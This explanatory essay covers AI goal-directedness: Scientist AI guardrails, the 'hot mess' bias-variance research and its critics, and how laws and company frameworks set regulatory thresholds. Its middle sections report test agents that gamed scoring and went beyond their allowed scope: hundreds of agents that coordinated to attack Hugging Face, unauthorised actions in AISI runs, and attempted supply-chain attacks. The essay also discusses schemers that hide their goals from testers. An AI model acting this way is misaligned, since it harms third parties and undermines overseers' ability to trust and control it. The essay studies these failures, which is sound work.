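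In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues recognise the danger that a user could keep asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. They also accept that instrumental goals might reappear if someone asks for plans. For example, a plan for a robot to win as many chess games as possible might include keeping the robot plugged in, because plans that leave it unplugged win fewer games.

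Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a guardrail, in which a second copy of Scientist AI estimates the chance that an answer or action would cause harm and blocks it if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, where the predictor would forecast the consequences before anyone installed it. Bengio and colleagues add that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. The guardrail also works only while people leave it switched on.

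Training could create goals in a predictor as well. If developers rewarded it for long-term accuracy, it could score better by making the world easier to predict. Even without such a reward, a prediction can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a trusted predictor announces 5%, but a 90% chance if the predictor announces 90%, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Both announcements would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor should make.

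Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The predictor can then no longer choose between the two announcements, but its answer may become inaccurate once people read it. Bengio and colleagues would then use a second copy of the predictor to judge whether publishing the answer would do harm.

### Misuse

Some dangers remain even if a predictor never acquires a goal, because people can use it to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives, or write propaganda tailored to particular voters. The 2026 safety proof covers neither deliberate misuse nor errors caused by a lack of data or computing power.

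The danger of misuse depends on how informative the system's answers are. Suppose a criminal knows that one of 1,000 formulas works and must test them one at a time to find it. He needs about 500 tests on average. If a predictor narrows the list to ten, he needs five or six. A program that names ten formulas at random gives him no such help, since the working formula is probably not among them.

A guardrail could block the criminal's question if it detected the danger, but a person who controls the whole system can remove the guardrail. Some people might build dangerous agents on purpose, for military or economic advantage or because they want AI to replace humanity. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures alone cannot prevent this, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.

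## When capable AI systems fail, is the failure random or directed?

A chess robot that robs a bank to further its goal fails in a directed way. A capable system could also fail randomly, making different mistakes on different days with no aim behind them, as a tired typist does. The argument from instrumental convergence is about directed failure. In experiments published in 2026, language models' errors became less consistent between attempts as the models reasoned for longer, which the researchers took as evidence that future failures may be more random. Later that year, hundreds of AI agents under test went beyond what their testers allowed, apparently in pursuit of a definite aim.

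### The hot mess theory

The experiments grew out of an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher who doubted that smarter machines would pursue their goals more consistently. He observed that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, keep changing their aims and sabotaging themselves. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. A coherent agent is roughly one that behaves as if it were maximising a single fixed utility function.

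Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 scientists he knew. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. One person did two of these jobs, but nobody ranked the list both ways, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

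Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He also pointed out that people may call behaviour incoherent just because they don't understand it. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because they do more things we can't explain.

Even if the theory is true, smarter systems aren't necessarily safer. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples from 10 to 30 while the fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.3, effectiveness still rises from 5 to 9. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* made a similar point, noting that the argument seems to assume an agent can be harmed only by one that plans more coherently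 than it does. That assumption is false, because a badly run logging company can clear a forest full of single-minded beetles. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, would rather ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

Sohl-Dickstein's better argument was that an incoherent system would make visible mistakes at every stage of its development, giving people more chances to notice the problem. A system that consistently pursued a slightly wrong goal might instead seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with people's interests. He expected the harm from incoherent systems to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation.

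### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaced the raters' impressions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They used a standard method that splits error into bias and variance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias but no variance. If it instead reads two kilograms too high half the time and two too low the other half, it has variance but no bias. The average squared error is 4 in both cases.

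For a model that answers the same question many times,

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

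The team tested models that were leading in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, 500 programming tasks from SWE-Bench, where automatic tests check the model's code, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

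The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice sets, they used ten versions of the worked examples that preceded each question and drew three answers for each version, so the variation they measured came partly from changes in the prompt and partly from random token sampling. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

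### Longer reasoning, larger models

Their most robust finding is that, on every task and for every model they measured, error-incoherence was higher when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Length might only be a sign of difficulty, since models reason for longer about harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those longer than the median for that question and those shorter. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. This makes difficulty alone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the higher incoherence. One critic suggested that a short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long argument can be made for any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models.

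The results for model size were mixed. On questions that needed little reasoning, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On questions that needed the most reasoning, they had higher error-incoherence, because their bias fell faster than their variance. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in the Llama 3 models, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest questions. In the Qwen3 tests, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

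Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. The surface is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the program starts at a random point and takes steps of equal length. The networks had to predict each step from the current position. When the networks then moved on their own, the larger ones came closer to the right place on average, but their variance shrank more slowly with size than their bias did. The team concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

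That interpretation is questionable. The networks always took the most probable step, so walks from the same point would have been identical, and the variance can only come from the different starting points. The largest network also had only about five million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Averaging over attempts reduced variance, as theory predicts. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and does not change the bias. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging four answers reduces it to 0.43, and averaging 32 reduces it to 0.09. Raising the models' reasoning limit also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is often impractical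 for agents that act in the world, because they can't undo an action and try it again.

### Scoring a guesser

A system without any rationality would not score close to 1, despite the measure's name, as a calculation with four-option questions shows. The calculation represents each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's list and the correct one, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

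On a question with four options, a uniform guesser picks each option 1/4 of the time on average. Its squared bias is (3/4)<sup>2</sup> + 3 × (1/4)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.75. It is wrong three times in four, and each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so its average error is 1.5. The remaining 0.75 is variance, which is half of the total error, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

| Answerer | Average error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
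|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time on each question, errors spread evenly | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Right 90% of the time on each question, otherwise always gives the same wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always gives the same wrong answer to the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

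An answerer with no knowledge is in the middle of the error-incoherence scale, and a good student who makes occasional slips is near the top. A device stuck on one wrong answer is at the bottom, along with an expert who has a few firm misconceptions. Error-incoherence describes how a system's errors are distributed, not how many there are or whether the system has a goal, so it does not measure a lack of rationality.

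Error-incoherence also depends on the form of the answer. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for the probability of each option, so that the models could report uncertainty without having to guess. A random guesser's error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0 if it instead reported 25% for every option every time, because its answers would have no variance. The main results also use a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one, though they found the same general pattern with both.

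If a model is right with probability *p* on each question and spreads its errors evenly, its error-incoherence is

$$1 - \frac{2}{3}(1-p)$$

Under this formula, error-incoherence rises from 0.73 at 60% accuracy to 0.99 at 99%. A model that made the same kind of scattered slips, but fewer of them, would seem to become more incoherent as it improved. Real models do not follow the formula exactly, since the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but it still makes a rise with model size hard to interpret. The finding about reasoning length is less open to this objection. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, which by the formula would have lowered their error-incoherence, but it rose.

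The fourth row of the table matters most for safety. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability *q* and the right answer otherwise, the squared bias is 2*q*<sup>2</sup> and the total error is 2*q*, so the error-incoherence is 1 − *q*. This score is the same whether the wrong answer is a slip or deliberate sabotage.

Deliberate randomness also looks like error. In Kuhn's poker game, the second player should bluff one time in three when she holds the lowest card and her opponent passes. A tester who counted passing as the right answer would give her an error-incoherence of 0.67, even though she is playing perfectly.

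### Criticism and revision

The paper's first version used the plain word "incoherence", which caused much of the later argument. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objected that the researchers switched between their technical definition of the word and its ordinary meaning. He imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all its error would count as incoherent, but he argued that it could still coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests.

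One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term for what they had studied. The researcher noted that people also use "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that fit together within a single attempt, and that the paper had measured neither. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety.

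The team then revised both the paper and the blog post about it. In the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, they had written that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised abstract, the models' failures become more incoherent, and the measure is called error-incoherence. This small change matters because a model can succeed most of the time by following a long, well-organised plan and still fail in scattered ways.

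RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis on model size. He thought that incoherence had stayed the same or fallen in larger models in most of the experiments. The team replied that incoherence clearly rose with model size in two of three settings and that the third was mixed. But one of those two settings was Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which didn't measure errors, and the other used small networks walking downhill. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship in language models as inconsistent, which seems right.

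Another objection is that the paper compares bias to misalignment, the pursuit of goals that people did not intend, when bias can also come from inability. The smaller networks in the downhill experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the path, and RobertM saw no sign that they were aiming anywhere else. If larger networks lose this kind of bias quickly, they have become more able, but we still don't know how quickly a system would lose a wrong goal.

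The team and its critics disagree most about schemers, systems that hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. RobertM wrote that the paper had assumed such systems away. The team replied that a schemer fits easily into its framework because it would consistently cause an outcome that people don't want, which the framework counts as bias. This is true of a schemer that has begun to act, but one that behaved well in every test would have no such bias for testers to measure, and any errors it did make could be random.

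There is still a reasonable case that scattered errors are mildly reassuring. Suppose a system was very good at achieving things but had acquired the wrong goal. It would usually know the best way to reach that goal, so it should depart from what people wanted in much the same way each time. It would also need to keep the same goal, because changing goals every day would undo its own work. Scattered errors in a capable model are therefore some evidence against a single wrong goal. But the evidence is weak, because the tasks in these experiments were mostly examination questions and programming exercises, few of which gave a model much opportunity to pursue a goal of its own.

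The team also acknowledge that they can calculate bias only where there is a definite right answer. They believe their tasks rewarded what the designers wanted, but they expect capable models to pursue a badly chosen reward consistently. So they recommend more work on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

### Seven hundred agents

An incident in July 2026 looks much like reward hacking. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to test how well its models could break into computer systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was outside the scope of their task, and their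 written reasoning showed that they recognised this.

METR looked for the agents' apparent aims in their messages and reasoning. Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the test's designers had included targets that nobody could break into in the required way. These agents looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

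As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They acted like the woman who reaches for petrol because she thinks it is gin. Their conduct made sense given their aim and their false belief about the check, and would have made little sense without both.

This behaviour would be very hard to explain as a collection of random slips. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and those who accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Once the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined it. The effort was far from perfectly organised, since agents sometimes got into conflicts, and they never found a general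 way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

In defending the paper, the *Hot Mess* team had argued that if a model's errors are mostly variance, its copies are unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal. That may hold when copies run separately. At OpenAI, the copies could read each other's messages, and many had the same problem to solve, so hundreds adopted the same aim. The incident does support the team's advice to worry about reward hacking.

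METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. We also can't infer from one incident what share of failures are directed, because an agent that loses track of its task and gives up does not prompt an investigation.

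### Ten runs out of 122

A second incident that month gives a better idea of how often such things happen, because the testers counted the runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to solve challenges on them, over 122 runs. The agents could also reach the real internet. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

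AISI found no such action in the other 112 runs, so a tester who had watched only a handful could easily have missed the behaviour. When it did occur, it followed a pattern. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors". According to CyberScoop, the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

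Axios also describes a test in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake. The test involved a fictional company, and the models broke into a real website with the same name. Here too the agents pursued a definite target but misidentified it.

### Between runs and within a run

AISI later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in an entirely simulated environment. The model attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were out of scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the result as especially relevant to the volunteers who maintain freely shared software, because the model attacked simulated versions of them.

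Suppose a model carries out such an attack in 30% of its runs. Error-incoherence correctly shows that the model's conduct varies between runs, but it can't show what happens during a run. If staying within scope counts as the right answer and attacking as the only wrong one, the formula 1 − *q* gives the model a score of 0.7. That score would support calling the model's behaviour erratic, as someone who knew only the attack rate might. A model that attacked in one run out of a thousand would score 0.999, and one that attacked every time would score 0.

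An attack of this kind takes many steps that depend on each other. Suppose there are ten, and at each step an agent has four possible commands, only one of which continues the attack. An agent that picked commands at random would almost never complete the attack. To complete it in 30% of runs, an agent has to choose the right command with a geometric average probability of about 89% per step. More realistically, something early in the run, such as how the agent first describes the problem, determines whether it will attack, and after that it proceeds fairly reliably. It would then be like the driver who picks a destination at random and drives there skilfully.

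How often a model misbehaves also depends on its situation. Socket mentions another simulation, in which Astra set off 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, while GPT-5.6 Sol set off 73. But Astra set off more warnings than Sol for searching for credentials, and Socket cautions that good results in the tested settings do not prove that Astra will stay within scope everywhere.

Variation between runs offers little protection when people run a model many times. If each run is independent and a model attacks in 30% of them, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is about 97%. If it attacks in 6%, the chance is still about 46%. When a model answers exam questions, a user can correct a mistake that appears in three of ten answers by taking the majority answer, but a majority vote can't undo attacks that an agent has already carried out in three of ten runs.

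## What do laws and company safety rules use as their threshold?

Testers often have to run a model many times to measure how often it attacks something, and regulators must decide beforehand which systems to scrutinize this closely. None of the main rules from Europe, California, OpenAI or Anthropic uses rationality or goal-directedness as its threshold. They use how developers built a system, how much computation went into it, how much money the developer makes, what people use the system for, and which dangerous things it can do.

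### Explicit or implicit objectives

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies only to machines that meet its definition of an AI system. The machine must work with some autonomy. It must also infer from its input, for "explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It can meet the definition whether or not it keeps learning after release.

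The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each part of the definition. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, when the definition began to apply, and adopted the text in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The clause about objectives sounds like a test for goals. An explicit objective is one the developer encodes, such as a reward to maximise. An implicit objective is one people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Deducing objectives this way resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but without his requirement that ascribing a goal should improve our predictions. As Shah's example of the twitching robot shows, an observer free to choose any goal can find one to fit any behaviour.

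The guidelines set no minimum for how well a system must pursue its objective. They exclude some kinds of software from the definition, almost always because the software lacks inference rather than because it lacks objectives.

### What "infers" means

The European Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition". It reads "infer" broadly, to include the techniques that developers use to build a system. One group of techniques is machine learning, as in a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled as spam or not spam. The other group uses knowledge that people encode, as in early medical programs that used doctors' rules to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

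*Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, distinguishes AI systems from software that only executes rules written by people. The guidelines therefore exclude ordinary spreadsheets, databases, and programs that predict tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They even exclude some machine learning, such as a model that speeds up an established physics simulation.

The guidelines' most surprising example is a chess program that uses minimax, which falls outside the definition as a classical heuristic, although a spam filter falls inside it. A minimax program looks several moves ahead and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the best reply. Its exclusion is surprising partly because Dennett thought the best way to predict strong chess computers was to treat them as rational.

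The guidelines exclude the chess program on the grounds that it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that do count, because the program uses minimax, which is a search method. The European Commission says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that each system needs its own assessment, so a developer with a borderline product may not know whether the Act applies.

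### Four machines

Of the four machines in this table, the guidelines directly discuss only language models. The other answers apply their general reasoning.

| Machine | Does it infer how to generate outputs? | Is it an AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | No, it follows fixed instructions or measures physical noise | No |
| Plain thermostat | No, a person wrote its rule | No |
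| Untrained neural network | Not yet, because its weights come from chance and not from data | Probably not |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Yes, the model learned from text | Yes |

A thermostat that learned a household's habits might qualify as an AI system if it did more than take averages. It is less clear whether the untrained network qualifies. The definition covers a system both while it is being built and while it is in use, and not every element has to be present throughout, so a court could treat the network as an AI system under construction.

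Suppose an untrained network controls the mover in the cheese world and happens to seek cheese perfectly. A network that reached the same weights through training would have learned from data, so it would probably count as an AI system. The two networks would behave identically in every situation, so if the Act covered only one of them, no test of behaviour could explain why. Conversely, a chatbot that prints nonsense because somebody set its temperature to 100 presumably remains an AI system, because its developers built it by machine learning.

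### From the definition to the duties

Meeting the Act's definition of an AI system creates few duties by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots that people might mistake for humans.

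These classes depend mostly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. A language model that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while the same model writing birthday poems is not. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its objectives. An assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help a company's personnel department.

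An employer who rejected applicants with a random number generator would therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, because the generator is not an AI system. Horizon, the accounting software in the Post Office scandal, would probably also have fallen outside them if it had operated under the Act, since ordinary accounting software follows rules that people wrote. Other laws, such as those on employment and fraud, can still apply to people who rely on such machines.

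### Counting operations

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Article 51 presumes that such a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing the risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk if its training used less computation.

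A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and exceed it.

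The number of operations used in training doesn't measure what a model learned. If a developer used 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a network on random characters, the network could do no better than give every character the same probability, as the random program does. This part of the Act comes closest to addressing rationality where it requires a general-purpose model to perform tasks competently. The network could not competently perform any tasks, so the Act would still exclude it.

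California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish a framework, even if its model were identical to that of a developer with $600 million. OpenAI (2026) lists the act among the legal requirements its safety practices have to meet.

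California's definition of an AI model also mentions explicit or implicit objectives, but, as in Europe, this clause excludes very little. Some of the dangers the law addresses do suggest goals, such as a model evading its developer's control or deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable models similarly consider tendencies such as pursuing goals and resisting changes to those goals. In both cases, other criteria determine whether the rules cover a model, and goals matter afterward, in assessing or reporting a danger.

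### Dangerous capabilities

Company frameworks rely more on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a suitably equipped model at this level can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction.

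Under that description, Astra would qualify even if it attacked only when somebody asked it to. But a system with no instrumental rationality, such as a random program, would almost certainly fail at a task with so many steps, so the threshold excludes such systems even though it doesn't mention rationality.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers what models might do unasked. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment when OpenAI uses models internally, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, has risk tiers for loss of control as well as for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting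 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updates both. It also discusses misalignment at length, which is closer to the question of what a model is trying to do. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment broadly affecting a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Part of the evidence comes from training processes that Anthropic deliberately made adversarial. The report acknowledges that models' tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment is a judgement about harmful aims based on several kinds of evidence, not a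 threshold on a scale of goal-directedness.

How much a threshold matters also depends on what happens when it is crossed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules for models used inside the company.

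### Proposals to count agency

Some researchers would make agency itself a reason for regulation. An early statement comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who list four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

- It can achieve a goal without detailed instructions.
- It affects the world without a person stepping in.
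- It behaves as though someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- It makes decisions that depend on each other over a long period.

Someone who uses a search engine for a literature review still chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A system that could find and summarise the papers itself, given only the topic, would have more agency. A factory robot may work for months without an operator. Chan and colleagues call such a robot autonomous but not an agent, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

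They suggest that society could agree to bar systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance, health care or the military. They don't propose a figure, and they call for new ways to measure agency. They also state that their account does not consider rationality or irrationality, so their proposal would not directly test whether a system lacks rationality.

*Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) mentions rationality, along with ethical grounding and alignment with people's goals. But it proposes regulating AI agents based on more practical substitutes: autonomy, the complexity of decisions, adaptability and potential impact.

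*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a more detailed scheme with four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Generality is the range of tasks it can perform. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into parts, to generating goals without limit. The paper rates four systems as follows.

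| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity because it can respond to many kinds of complicated requests, while AlphaGo's only goal is to win at Go. But AlphaGo pursues that goal much more reliably, so goal complexity is different from the goal-directedness that MEG or the block tests measure.

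The scores are meant to guide oversight. A tester can check a system with a simple goal, such as summarising documents, by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote. If a system balances many subgoals, people may not be able to judge its results directly and may need to examine the model's internal workings. Systems with more autonomy would need closer monitoring, and those with more efficacy would need to meet stricter safety requirements.

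### Would agency make a better threshold?

The best reason to include agency in a threshold is that it can change without any change in training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that tools, memory and internet access can give the same underlying model a very different profile. A threshold based on the number of training operations would not reflect this difference. Rules based on use may not reflect it either, because the provider of a general agent may not know what people will ask it to do. Agency also matters directly to the argument from instrumental convergence.

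Measurement is the main difficulty. A developer can estimate training operations before building a model, and an accountant can check revenue. Capability is harder to measure, but a tester can at least give a model a definite task. Goal-directedness is harder still, because existing formulas can give the same system opposite scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that much work remains in choosing and validating measurements for their scales. They suggest judging goal complexity partly by how long a system's tasks take people, a measure METR uses, though this would reflect ability as well as goals.

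Even their worked examples are open to dispute. In their table of efficacy levels, they give a 3 to a system with comprehensive control of a simulated environment. AlphaGo has complete mastery of Go, but they give it a 1 because it can't change the rules. Another assessor might reasonably choose a higher number for AlphaGo, and a company facing costly duties would have an incentive to argue for a lower one.

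A company could also lower a system's score by splitting it up. It might sell a predictor that has no goals and leave customers to add the few lines of code that turn predictions into actions. Regulators would have to assess the combined system, and reassess it whenever someone gave it new tools.

A threshold based on goals would also miss machines that do harm without having goals. The random controller with four commands, one of which opens a dangerous valve, has no goal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that something without a goal is not an agent. But the controller acts directly on the physical world, and on their scale even a limited ability to do that has an efficacy of 3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A regulator who used efficacy alone would notice the controller, but would miss it if they first excluded everything without a goal. It would be safer to use an agency score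 to add duties for highly agentic systems, without exempting systems that score zero.
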